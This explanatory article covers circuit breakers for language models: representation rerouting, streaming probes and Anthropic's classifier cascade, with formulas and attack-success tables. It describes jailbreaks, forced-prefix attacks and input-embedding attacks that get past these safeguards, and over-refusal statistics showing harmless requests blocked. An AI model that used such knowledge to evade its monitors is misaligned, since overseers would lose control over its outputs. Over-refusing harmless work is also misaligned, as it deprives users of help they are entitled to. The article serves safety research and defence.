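# Circuit breakers for language models: stopping or redirecting generation and reasoning when harm is recognised

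## What is a circuit breaker in a language model?

A circuit breaker in a language model is a mechanism that interrupts or redirects the model's output during generation, once some signal of harm becomes strong enough. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, June 2024) introduced the term in this sense, borrowing it from electrical wiring. Developers also filter a model's inputs and outputs and train it to refuse harmful requests. A circuit breaker differs from these safeguards because it can act partway through a response, such as two hundred words into an answer or halfway through the reasoning that comes before one. The argument for acting this late is based on how a model produces text and on a gap that refusal training leaves.

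### How a model produces text

A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose adjustable numbers (the weights) developers set by training on huge amounts of text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response y is therefore a product:

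p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each token a language model generates depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has produced. Because the model generates text one token at a time, other software can intervene between tokens.

In each round, the text passes through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the main model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, and at each token every layer adds to a running list of 4,096 numbers. The list at a given token and layer is called a hidden state. The final hidden state at the last token yields the probabilities for the next token, and the last token is the only position whose calculation can draw on the entire text so far. Training determines what these numbers represent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that deeper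 layers tend to combine simple features into more abstract ones. Some of those features track whether the text is harmful, so a small classifier, or probe, can often detect harm from the hidden states.

Many current models also generate a reasoning trace, working written out before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle: what is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns? A model without a trace answered "sugar cube" and defended that answer. A reasoning model considered pencils, coffee beans and candles in its trace, then answered "coffee bean".

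A model generates its reasoning trace token by token, as it does its answer, and special markers separate the two (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*). Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw trace. Customers get either a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newest models, nothing. A circuit breaker can therefore act on a trace without the user seeing the text that triggered it.

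### Refusal training and the first few tokens

Training on raw text produces a base model, which will continue almost any text. Developers then train it further on example answers and with rewards for good responses, and part of this training teaches it to refuse harmful requests. These refusals tend to start the same way. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, on 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its responses opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

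They then took the base version of the same model, which had no refusal training, and forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and from 85.4% to 1.0% with Google's Gemma-7B. Those few words reduced harmful answers nearly as much as safety training does, presumably because in ordinary writing an apology like that isn't followed by instructions.

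This suggests that training can make a model look safe merely by making it likely to open with a refusal. To check whether this happens in real models, Qi and colleagues compared a trained model with its base version at each token of harmful answers. They measured the KL divergence between the two, which is how far apart their probabilities for the next token were. The models differed a great deal over the first few tokens and much less after that. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and offer a plausible explanation for it. People who write training examples do not write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In the reward stage, the model is scored on its own responses, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, harmful openings are too rare to be penalised often.

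A response that starts by complying also tends to go on complying. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer and let the models continue, the share of harmful results rose from near zero to over 50%. Newer models have the same problem. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that 25 tokens of a harmful opening cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10% in models including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, to below 25% after 100 tokens.

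One remedy is to train on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which Qi and colleagues tried with some success. This seems mostly to make the failure happen later in the response. When Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, a version with this training refused in about half of cases after 500 tokens of harmful text, compared with about 1% or less for the ordinary version. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described current models as shallow in this sense, but it cited the 2024 finding rather than a new survey of models.

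So a safeguard that acts only at the start of a response does little once the start has gone wrong. Checking later also gives a detector more evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the hidden states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped right after the prompt but separated clearly several hundred tokens into the response, provided they were read at the right kind of token.

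### Signal, threshold, place and action

Every circuit breaker has four parts, including a signal and a threshold. The signal is a quantity that should rise as the output becomes harmful. It may come from a probe on the hidden states or from a streaming classifier, which scores the text of a response as it appears. The threshold is the signal value at which the circuit breaker trips. Lowering it catches more harm but also interrupts more harmless work, and no threshold avoids this trade-off.

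A circuit breaker can act on the prompt, the reasoning trace, the answer or a tool call. A check on the prompt alone is a borderline case, because there is no output yet to interrupt. *SafeThinker* (2026) describes one such system, which sorts requests by risk and refuses the riskiest outright. Deployed checks can cover more than the user's own words. On Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic's classifiers review everything the model reads, including files and web search results.

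Tool calls matter because many models now work as agents that run commands, open web pages and send messages. The circuit breaker has to trip before a tool call goes through, because a sent email can't be taken back, whereas a text answer stopped halfway can be harmless.

The fourth part is the action. There are six main ones:

- stop the output
- replace it with a refusal
- discard it and generate again
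- insert a reminder into the text and let the model carry on
- change the hidden states
- hand the request to another model

### Two families with one name

Zou and colleagues at the security company Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety defined circuit breaking broadly, as a family of techniques to "monitor or remap" the hidden states behind harmful output. Monitoring and remapping are quite different, and using one name for both causes a good deal of confusion.

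Remapping happens during training. Representation rerouting, the method Zou and colleagues are best known for, changes the model's weights to push the hidden states behind harmful output away from their original direction, so that the output breaks down. The signal, the threshold and the action are all in the weights, with no separate detector, so an operator who finds that the circuit breaker triggers too easily can't adjust the threshold directly and must retrain the model.

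Monitoring leaves the model unchanged. A detector produces a signal, and separate software acts on it. The same paper contains a much less discussed example, in which a probe checks every token of the response. If the probe flags even one, the system halts and replaces the output with a refusal message. Anthropic's classifiers are also a form of monitoring. The operator can adjust the detection threshold at any time. But because the detector is separate from the model, people who download the weights and run the model themselves can leave the detector out.

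A developer can use both. Zou and colleagues point out that a probe could detect when rerouting has begun, so that the system ends the response with a clear message instead of continuing to generate nonsense.

The phrase is slightly older than the 2024 paper, which cites *Circuit breaking*, earlier work on removing a behaviour from a model by disabling selected parts of the network (targeted ablation). That edit is permanent, and it is not what people usually mean by the term now.

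### What the user sees

In an invented case, a man writes that his girlfriend will not tell him where she goes at night, and asks how to put a tracking app on her phone without her noticing. The model's reasoning trace reads: "The user wants to track his partner in secret. That is covert surveillance and probably illegal. But he may just be worried about her, so I could explain which apps stay hidden." The signal might pass the threshold at the third sentence, or it might stay low throughout the trace and trip the circuit breaker only when two sentences of an answer are already on the screen.

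| Action | Trip in the trace | Trip two sentences into the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | No answer, perhaps a notice | Two sentences that break off |
| Replace with a refusal | "I can't help with this request" | The same line, with the two sentences gone or still standing above it |
| Discard and generate again | A longer wait, then an answer that may or may not refuse | The two sentences vanish and a new answer starts |
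| Insert a reminder | An answer that declines the tracking and perhaps takes up the worry | An answer that changes course partway |
| Change the hidden states | A refusal or gibberish, depending on the method | Two sensible sentences, then a refusal or gibberish |
| Hand over to another model | An answer from the other model, ideally with a notice | A notice and a fresh answer |

Once text has reached the screen, the user may have read or copied it, so removing it is only partly effective. A system can hold back a few sentences until a check has cleared them, but this slows the response.

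Some of these actions are less simple than they look in the table. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5 through the programming interface, Anthropic returns a technically normal response with the stop reason "refusal", and the application's developer decides what the user sees. *SafeThinker* uses the same apology as the replacement text for every high-risk request, so that the wording reveals nothing. Generating again may well fail in the same way, because the same model gets the same prompt.

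A reminder can be just the marker that normally opens the model's turn, instead of a sentence. In one version of their method, Zhang and colleagues pause the output at intervals, for instance every 100 tokens, insert this marker into a copy of the text so far, and let the model continue the copy for up to 20 tokens. If a refusal appears, the user gets that refusal and the original output ends. Otherwise, the system discards the copy and resumes the original output.

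Fallback, which means handing the request to another model, is the least disruptive outcome for a user the classifier has flagged by mistake. Anthropic passes many requests flagged on its Fable models to a less capable Opus model and tells the user it has done so, but it blocks some requests with no fallback.

### Two error rates

Two numbers measure how well a circuit breaker works. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of deliberate attacks, that obtain a harmful answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. Either number alone may reflect only where the threshold is set, because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, and a breaker that never trips adds no refusals.

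A fair comparison holds either the false alarm rate or the attack success rate fixed. When Zou and colleagues compared their probes with rerouting on Llama-3-8B, they tuned the probes' threshold until false alarms on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, roughly matched those of the rerouted model. They then compared attack success, averaged over plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack.

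| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 32.6% | 2.2% |
| With a linear probe | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| With a small neural network as probe | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| With representation rerouting | 3.1% | 6.2% |

Rerouting performed best in this test. The attackers did not know about the probes, which would probably do worse against attackers who did. Each of the three methods nearly tripled refusals of ordinary requests (right-hand column).

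The over-refusal rate also depends heavily on which harmless requests are tested. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier from Meta, caught 94.6% of one set of harmful continuations. It wrongly flagged 1.3% of XSTest, a set of innocent requests that sound dangerous, but 13.2% of MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

Reporting only attack success or only over-refusal can even reverse the verdict on whether a model has improved. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts to four open reasoning models, with the reasoning trace switched on and off. For most prompts, the trace made no difference to whether the model usually refused. Where it did, three of the models became more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, while gpt-oss-20b became more likely to refuse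 both. Reasoning therefore lowered gpt-oss-20b's attack success rate but raised its over-refusal rate, and did the opposite for the other three models.

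## How does representation rerouting make harmful generation break down?

For representation rerouting, Zou and colleagues trained models with seven and eight billion weights for an extra 150 steps, which took about 20 minutes on one data-centre chip. Afterwards the model runs at the same speed as before. Several of the method's later weaknesses result from choices made in this training.

### The training text

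The training needs a circuit breaker set of harmful text, for which the model's hidden states should change, and a retain set of text for which they should stay the same.

Zou and colleagues built the circuit breaker set by having an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They removed examples worded too much like those in HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests they planned to test on. The retain set combined UltraChat, a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, with XSTest, a set of innocent requests that sound dangerous.

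Llama-3-8B needed different training data because Meta had already trained it to refuse. When such a model reads a harmful request, its hidden states may mostly reflect the coming refusal, so training on them would miss the states that produce harmful text. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests and kept the harmful answers. The model then processes the text as if it were already partway through complying, as it would be after a successful jailbreak. This change cut the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

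Llama-3's retain set also included examples of refusals. Without them, attack success fell further, to 0.6%, but the model did worse on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions in conversation.

### The two losses

Training compares a frozen copy of the original model with a second copy on the same text. The second copy starts out behaving identically but has low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. Each adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to one of the model's large matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, a common choice, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Zou and colleagues found that adapters made training steadier and preserved more of the model's other abilities.

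The adapters sit in layers 0 to 20 of the model's 32, and the comparison takes place at layers 10 and 20. Let h be the hidden state in the frozen copy at one of those layers, and h′ the hidden state at the same place in the version under training. The loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. On text from the circuit breaker set it is

L_s = ReLU(cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

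The cosine is 1 when the two states point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. ReLU turns any negative number into zero and leaves the rest alone. On text from the retain set the loss is

L_r = ‖h − h′‖₂

This is the straight-line distance between the two states, so any change at all increases it.

Suppose a hidden state had two numbers instead of 4,096, and the original state on some harmful sentence was (1, 0). Three possible new states would count as follows.

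| New state h′ | Cosine with (1, 0) | L_s | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | Pushes the state further round |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | None |
| (−0.2, 0.98) | −0.2 | 0 | None |

Training therefore stops pushing the new state away from the old one once the two are at right angles. Zou and colleagues say only that they wanted to avoid driving the similarity below zero. A plausible reason is that an exactly opposite state would still hold the original information with its sign flipped, whereas a state at right angles has no component in the original direction.

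The total loss is a weighted sum, and the weights change during training:

L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r, with c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps, and α is a constant, which Zou and colleagues set to 10 for Llama-3 and 5 for Mistral-7B. With α = 10 the weights run like this:

| Point in training | c_s | c_r | What a cosine of 0.8 adds to the loss |
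|---|---|---|---|
| Start (t = 0) | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Middle (t = T/2) | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| End (t = T) | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The retain weight can start at zero because the two versions of the model are still identical, so there is no damage to repair. By the end of training, the two losses have equal weights but may not have equal influence, because L_s can never exceed 1 while L_r has no upper limit.

### Why the target is not a random vector

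Rerouting grew out of unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. An unlearning method from earlier in 2024, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), also holds harmless hidden states in place, but it pushes the hazardous ones towards a fixed destination. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, write its loss on hazardous text as

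‖h′ − c·u‖²

where u is a random vector and c sets its length. Rerouting has no destination and only rules out the original direction.

Zou and colleagues objected to the random vector because the constant c needs a lot of tuning and because there is no reason to think that a random destination is the least useful one for producing harm. On Llama-3, training with RMU's loss never converged. A variant with a fresh random target at each step did converge, but it left average attack success at 9.7%, against 2.5% for rerouting. On Mistral-7B, RMU reduced attack success to 2.8%, against 7.0% for rerouting, but it scored lower on MT-Bench, with 7.1 out of 10 against 7.5.

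The case for rerouting therefore rests largely on how well it preserves the model's capabilities, and a separate comparison supports this. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models themselves with rerouting and RMU, then tested them against eight sets of attacks and harmful requests. On Mistral-7B, RMU again had the lower attack success rate, 16.2% against 19.2% for rerouting. But its average over eight capability tests was 47.3, compared with 59.0 for rerouting and 59.2 for the untouched model. On Llama-3, rerouting did better on both measures. Where the representations are rerouted may also have side effects, as *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that the choice of target vector influences how the model behaves and what it can do.

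### Why the output turns to nonsense

Both losses act on hidden states rather than words. L_s pushes harmful hidden states away from their old direction, but no example shows the model what to write in place of the harmful text. The layers above 20 have no adapters, and they learned to predict the next token from familiar hidden states. Given an unfamiliar state, they produce probabilities that favour no sensible continuation. The chosen token is added to the text, so the model predicts the next token from text that is already broken.

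Llama-3 still usually refuses politely when someone asks it outright for something harmful, because its original refusal training survives. It produces nonsense when a jailbreak gets past that training.

Zou and colleagues observed this by feeding Llama-3 the opening words of a dangerous answer. While the model was still processing those words, its hidden states turned sharply away from the original model's from layer 10 upwards, but barely changed at layer 5. The states often also grew much larger, although the losses do not control their size. With Mistral-7B and a lightly disguised version of the opening, the change appeared only after the model began generating text. Zou and colleagues say that models under attack commonly start a harmful answer, then lapse into meaningless text before revealing any harmful information. They suggest that training could instead steer harmful states towards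 a refusal or the token that ends a response, but they did not try either.

Broken text is also hard to score. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) attacked the released Llama-3 circuit breaker model by directly altering its numerical inputs, and counted the best of six attempts on each of 41 harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 90% of the requests according to HarmBench's automatic judge, but on 29% according to a second judge, StrongREJECT. They attribute the gap to HarmBench's judge, whose verdicts tend to depend on the opening words of a response even when the rest is nonsense.

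### The 2024 results

The main test averaged results across plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. Zou and colleagues also applied representation rerouting to LLaVA-NeXT, a model that takes images as well as text, and tested Llama-3 as an agent on 100 requests for harmful actions such as sending fraudulent emails.

| Share of harmful requests that succeeded | Before | After rerouting |
|---|---|---|
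| Mistral-7B, average | 76.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, average | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, ordinary images | 77.4% | 2.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, images altered to draw out harmful answers | 91.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3-8B as agent, plain request | 58% | 8% |
| Llama-3-8B as agent, forced to start with a tool call | 82% | 14% |

Forced openings most directly expose the weakness of refusal training. When the attacker supplied the first words of a compliant answer, rerouting cut the success rate of attacks on Llama-3 from 84.9% to 3.3%. A written instruction to avoid harm did far less in comparable cases. It halved the agent's compliance with plain requests, but compliance was still 78% when the agent had to start with a tool call. The instruction did not help against the altered images.

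Scores on MT-Bench and on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests fell by less than 1%. The rerouted Mistral scored 7.5 on MT-Bench, while R2D2, an earlier Mistral model trained against one specific attack, scored 6.0. Attacks on R2D2 succeeded 31.7% of the time on average.

Zou and colleagues also released Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines rerouting with other ways of controlling hidden states. Attacks on it succeeded 0.8% of the time on average, and it scored higher than the original model on both capability measures. These results therefore don't show the effect of rerouting alone.

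The capability scores do not measure whether a model still answers harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Yousefpour and colleagues tested the released Llama-3 circuit breaker model on such prompts from WildJailbreak. It answered 52.4% of them, while the original model answered 92.0%. The two models scored nearly the same on XSTest, but XSTest had been part of the retain set, so that result is weak evidence of how the circuit breaker model handles unfamiliar prompts. The drop does not seem inherent to the method, since a version that Yousefpour and colleagues trained on their own data answered 89.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts.

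Zou and colleagues argue that rerouting doesn't need to anticipate particular attacks, because the hidden states behind a harmful answer are the same however the attacker obtained it. Their results support this for the attacks they tried, but Simko and colleagues note that attacks on the model's numerical inputs have since been more successful.

Developers can't count on rerouting to cover a kind of harm they leave out of the circuit breaker set. Zou and colleagues split the training text into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. The Llama-3 models were each well protected against the category they were trained on. Their protection against the others depended largely on how similar the training text was to the test. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities carried over better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. The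 difference between training and test categories mattered less for Mistral-7B.

The 2024 paper notes that its tests covered only single exchanges, not long conversations, and only content that a model should never produce for anyone. Rerouting also doesn't defend against attacks whose intended output isn't harmful in itself, such as getting an image classifier to mislabel a picture.

### Later versions

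Most refinements try to specify where harmful hidden states should end up. Yousefpour and colleagues' RepBend replaces the cosine with the straight-line distance from the original harmful states, and trains the model to maximise it. A further term draws the hidden states for different harmful requests together, so that the model settles on one refusal-like response. With RepBend, average attack success over the eight sets was 3.2% on Mistral-7B and 3.1% on Llama-3, compared with 19.2% and 8.6% for rerouting trained on the same data. Nonsense output remains a second defence, since the model continued with random tokens when Yousefpour and colleagues forced it to begin by complying.

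Simko and colleagues point out, however, that a distance has no upper limit, so RepBend's training can diverge unless someone stops it at the right moment. They also found that RepBend's Llama-3 solved 49% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the original and circuit breaker models each solved 75%. This is hard to reconcile with Yousefpour and colleagues' own average over eight capability tests, including GSM8K, which fell only from 67.1 to 65.9.

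Simko and colleagues' own method uses a triplet loss, a standard tool from image recognition:

ReLU(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

The loss is zero once a state a is closer to p than to n by at least the margin m. The method uses this loss twice. In the first use, each new harmful state should be closer to the average of the new harmful states than to its own original. In the second, each new harmless state should be closer to its original than to that harmful average. Rerouting is provably a simplified special case of this method, with no term to separate harmless states from harmful ones or to gather the harmful ones together.

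This seems to matter when harmful text appears in an unfamiliar form. Simko and colleagues translated 159 HarmBench examples into five languages and scrambled their capitalisation. They then measured how far each method moved the hidden states for these variants, relative to the plain version, and took the worst case for each example. Rerouting averaged 0.63 and the triplet loss 0.80, where 1 means the variants moved as far as the plain version. The strongest text attack they tested succeeded on 13.75% of 80 requests against the circuit breaker model and on none against the triplet-loss model, whose GSM8K score fell by one point. They warn that a model trained this way can become incoherent when it mistakes a harmless input for a harmful one.

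Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *HiddenGuard* that rerouting is too coarse, because it can spoil a whole response when only part of it is harmful. They reuse its two losses and its schedule for monitoring, training adapters that produce a warning signal without changing the model's own computation. A second network uses this signal and the hidden states to score every token, and the system blanks out the harmful ones. They report a score above 90% on F1, which combines the share of harmful tokens caught with the share of flagged tokens that were harmful.

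In 2026, plain rerouting serves mainly as a baseline for newer methods, as in *RefusalGuard* (2026), on keeping models safe through later fine-tuning, and *BarrierSteer* (2026), on steering hidden states during generation.

### Reasoning models

Few researchers have applied rerouting to models that reason before they answer. In the most direct test, *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), Li, Si and colleagues rerouted four open reasoning models and measured how often each gave harmful responses to two standard sets of harmful requests, JailbreakBench and AdvBench.

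| Model | Harmful, JailbreakBench | Harmful, AdvBench | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama-8B | 33% → 2% | 29% → 5% | 88% → 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen-7B | 45% → 47% | 29% → 40% | 92% → 92% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43% → 41% | 28% → 27% | 93% → 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen-14B | 23% → 17% | 21% → 20% | 94% → 86% |

Rerouting worked on the Llama model and did little or nothing for the other three, two of which also lost eight points in mathematics. Li and colleagues suspect that the Llama model writes more like the examples in the circuit breaker set. That would fit the finding on categories of harm, and would mean that rerouting protects against text that resembles its training text in style as well as subject. The comparison may somewhat disadvantage rerouting, because Li and colleagues ran it with the layers they had picked for their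 own method.

That method, SafeReAct, moves hidden states towards ones that already produce refusals, instead of pushing them away from harmful ones. Li and colleagues first disable the parts of the network most specific to reasoning, which makes the model refuse far more often. They then train the full model so that its hidden states on harmful requests move towards those of the disabled copy, using the same schedule of weights as Zou and colleagues. This training needs no harmful answers. Harmful responses fell to 0% or 1% on both sets for all four models, and mathematics scores dropped by at most two points.

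Wang and colleagues found a different problem when they applied RMU to reasoning models. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, RMU cut the 8B model's share of correct final answers from 61.8% to 30.7%, not far above guessing. But 19.7% of the reasoning traces still contained relevant knowledge or pointed to the right answer.

Wang and colleagues also tried pushing away the hidden states of the reasoning traces. Only 1.0% of traces still leaked, but the 8B model's accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science fell to zero. Adding mathematical reasoning traces to the retain set brought average accuracy back to 52.6%, compared with 52.7% before unlearning, and leakage stayed at 1.0%. This fix may not carry over to other kinds of model. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested the method on models that also take images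 and found severe damage to reasoning, with traces that often got stuck repeating words such as "wait".

A reasoning trace that discusses harm only in order to refuse is a harder case for rerouting. In the invented example of the man who wants to track his girlfriend, a careful trace would restate the request, call it covert surveillance, and perhaps consider what such an app does before deciding not to help. Some of those sentences could produce hidden states close to the ones that rerouting has pushed away. If the trace becomes incoherent at that point, the model never reaches its refusal and has to answer from nonsense. The man gets gibberish or nothing instead of a clear refusal and some advice about the relationship. A security engineer or a nurse with a legitimate question that needed similar reasoning would lose a useful answer.

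The risk of a mistaken breakdown grows with the length of the output. For illustration, if each 100-token stretch had a 0.1% chance of triggering one, independently of the others, a 200-token answer would fail about 0.2% of the time and a 20,000-token trace about 18% of the time (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

The danger may be smaller than this. A hidden state depends on everything before it, so a sentence about surveillance may produce quite different hidden states in a trace heading for a refusal than in a set of instructions. Zou and colleagues' retain set already protected short refusals in Llama-3, and a developer could add long traces that weigh up a harmful request and then decline it. But such traces can contain harmful details, and training the model to preserve them might also preserve the leak that Wang and colleagues were trying to stop. Their experiments and those of Li and colleagues scored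 harmful responses, leaked knowledge and mathematics, so they don't show how often rerouting would break a trace that was about to end in a refusal.

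## How is harm recognised while the model is still generating?

A monitoring circuit breaker doesn't change the model's weights, so it depends entirely on its detector to recognise harm. This is harder than ordinary content moderation because the detector has to classify unfinished text. For example, an answer might open with "Most tracking apps read the phone's GPS chip and send its position to a server every few minutes." The next sentence might explain how to find a lost phone or how to hide the app from the phone's owner, and the opening doesn't show which.

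Training labels don't establish whether the opening about GPS chips is harmful either, because developers usually label whole exchanges, each made up of a prompt and a complete response. The same opening counts as harmful in one training example and harmless in another, depending on the text that follows.

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, to detect harm in complete responses. It wrongly flagged 7% of harmless responses when run on the complete text, but 37% when run on each response as it grew. The researchers attribute the increase to the mismatch between training on complete text and judging fragments. The number of fragments probably matters too, since each one is another chance of a false alarm.

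A developer can respond by keeping the whole-exchange labels and changing how training uses them, or by labelling smaller pieces of text.

### Training a probe on whole-exchange labels

Researchers at Anthropic kept the labels and changed the loss. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that scores every token Claude reads or writes:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

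Here ψ_t is the list of hidden states from all the model's layers at token t, joined end to end, and training sets W and b. The result z_t is a logit, a score that can take any value. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a probability of harm, so a logit of 0 means 50%, 4 means 98% and −4 means 2%.

During training, the probe's score at each token is the average over the last 16 tokens:

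z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Without averaging, one token with a very high score could cause a whole response to be flagged as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe did worse when the averaging window was much shorter or much longer.

The loss then compares these averages with the label y, which is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one:

L = Σ_t w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

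BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The weights w_t add up to 1 and are largest at the positions where the probe is most confident of harm. The constant τ, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly the weights are concentrated on those positions.

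The weights address a problem that arises when two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful. A hidden state depends only on the text so far, so the probe has to give both openings the same score. Ordinary cross-entropy counts every position equally, so training pushes that score up for the harmful exchange and down for the harmless one. The total loss is smallest at 50%, so the probe learns to assign a 50% probability of harm to plainly harmless text.

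Suppose each exchange has only four positions, two in the opening and two after it, and the probe scores the later positions correctly, at 4 in A and −4 in B.

| Score on the shared opening | Ordinary loss, A plus B | Weighted loss, A plus B |
|---|---|---|
| −4 (harmless) | 2.04 | 0.04 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The ordinary loss is lower for the undecided score, while the weighted loss is lower for the correct one. When the opening scores −4, it carries about 0.03% of the weight in exchange A, so scoring it as harmless adds almost nothing to the weighted loss.

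The probe can't achieve a low loss on A by scoring every position low. If all four positions in A scored −4, the weights would be equal and the loss would be about 4, so the probe must still score at least one position high. False alarms also raise the loss sharply. If one position in B scored 4 and the other three −4, that position would take 99.9% of the weight and the loss would again be about 4, compared with 1 under ordinary averaging. This heavy penalty suits a circuit breaker, because one trip ends the response.

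Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges from people trying to get past Anthropic's safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attack success rate was lowest when the probe used both the averaging and the weighting, and highest when it used neither. Reading every layer also lowered the rate, to about 1.4%. Training on more than a quarter of the available exchanges did not improve the probe.

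They also tried a loss that scores each position by the highest score so far. This imitates a circuit breaker exactly, but only the highest-scoring token affects training, which can make the probe hard to train. It did worse than the weighted loss, even when they phased it in gradually.

These tests count an attack as stopped if the classifier flags it at any point, even near the end of a harmful answer. The results are therefore much better evidence of whether the probe catches harm than of how soon it does.

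### From a score to a trip

In use, the system replaces the 16-token average with a running average, which needs to store only one number between tokens:

s_t = (1 − a) · s_(t−1) + a · z_t

The smoothing weight a controls how fast the average responds. In an example with values chosen here for illustration, the weight is 0.25, the threshold is 0, and the response turns harmful around the third reading.

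| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −4 | −3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Running average | −4.00 | −3.75 | −2.56 | −0.67 | 0.75 | 1.81 |

The circuit breaker trips on the fifth reading, two tokens after the logit first became positive. A single reading of 5 right after the −4 would have raised the average only to −1.75, so an isolated spike of that size would not trip the breaker.

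A smaller weight filters out more noise but responds later. With a weight of 0.12, which is closer to a 16-token window, the same response would trip on the seventh reading if the 5s continued. A few extra tokens rarely matter in a written answer, but a short tool call might be complete before the average reached the threshold.

### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check only the answer. The second classifier could miss a harmful answer that looks innocent without its question, for instance when the prompt has given ordinary words a private meaning. A harmful request in a long prompt can also be hard to spot until the model starts to answer it.

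Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier, a separate language model that reads the answer together with the prompt. It judges the prompt first, then checks new tokens in batches as the protected model generates them, reading each batch in the context of the earlier text. Caching its computation on the earlier text reduces the compute needed for repeated checks. The change needed no new training method, because the existing prompt classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, also worked well on whole exchanges.

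Attackers found serious weaknesses in the new system less than half as often per attempt as in the earlier one. But the new system used 50% more computing power, because a Haiku-sized model now read every answer, a job a smaller model had done before.

### The cascade

Most traffic is unrelated to any harmful subject, so running a capable classifier on all of it wastes compute. A cascade first runs a detector that needs little compute, and runs the more demanding classifier only when that detector flags something. The first detector can have a low threshold, because a false alarm at that stage uses some extra compute but does not interrupt the user.

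Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two text classifiers, then replaced the smaller one with the probe. In the final version, which they tested on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

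If the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −5, the combined score is −0.6, and with a threshold of 0 the response continues. If the classifier's score is −3 instead, the combined score is 0.3 and the circuit breaker trips. A negative classifier score can therefore outweigh a positive probe score, but it has to be well below zero. In the December test, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, so it cleared more than 99% of those the probe escalated.

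| System | Computing cost, with the earlier system as 100 |
|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 |
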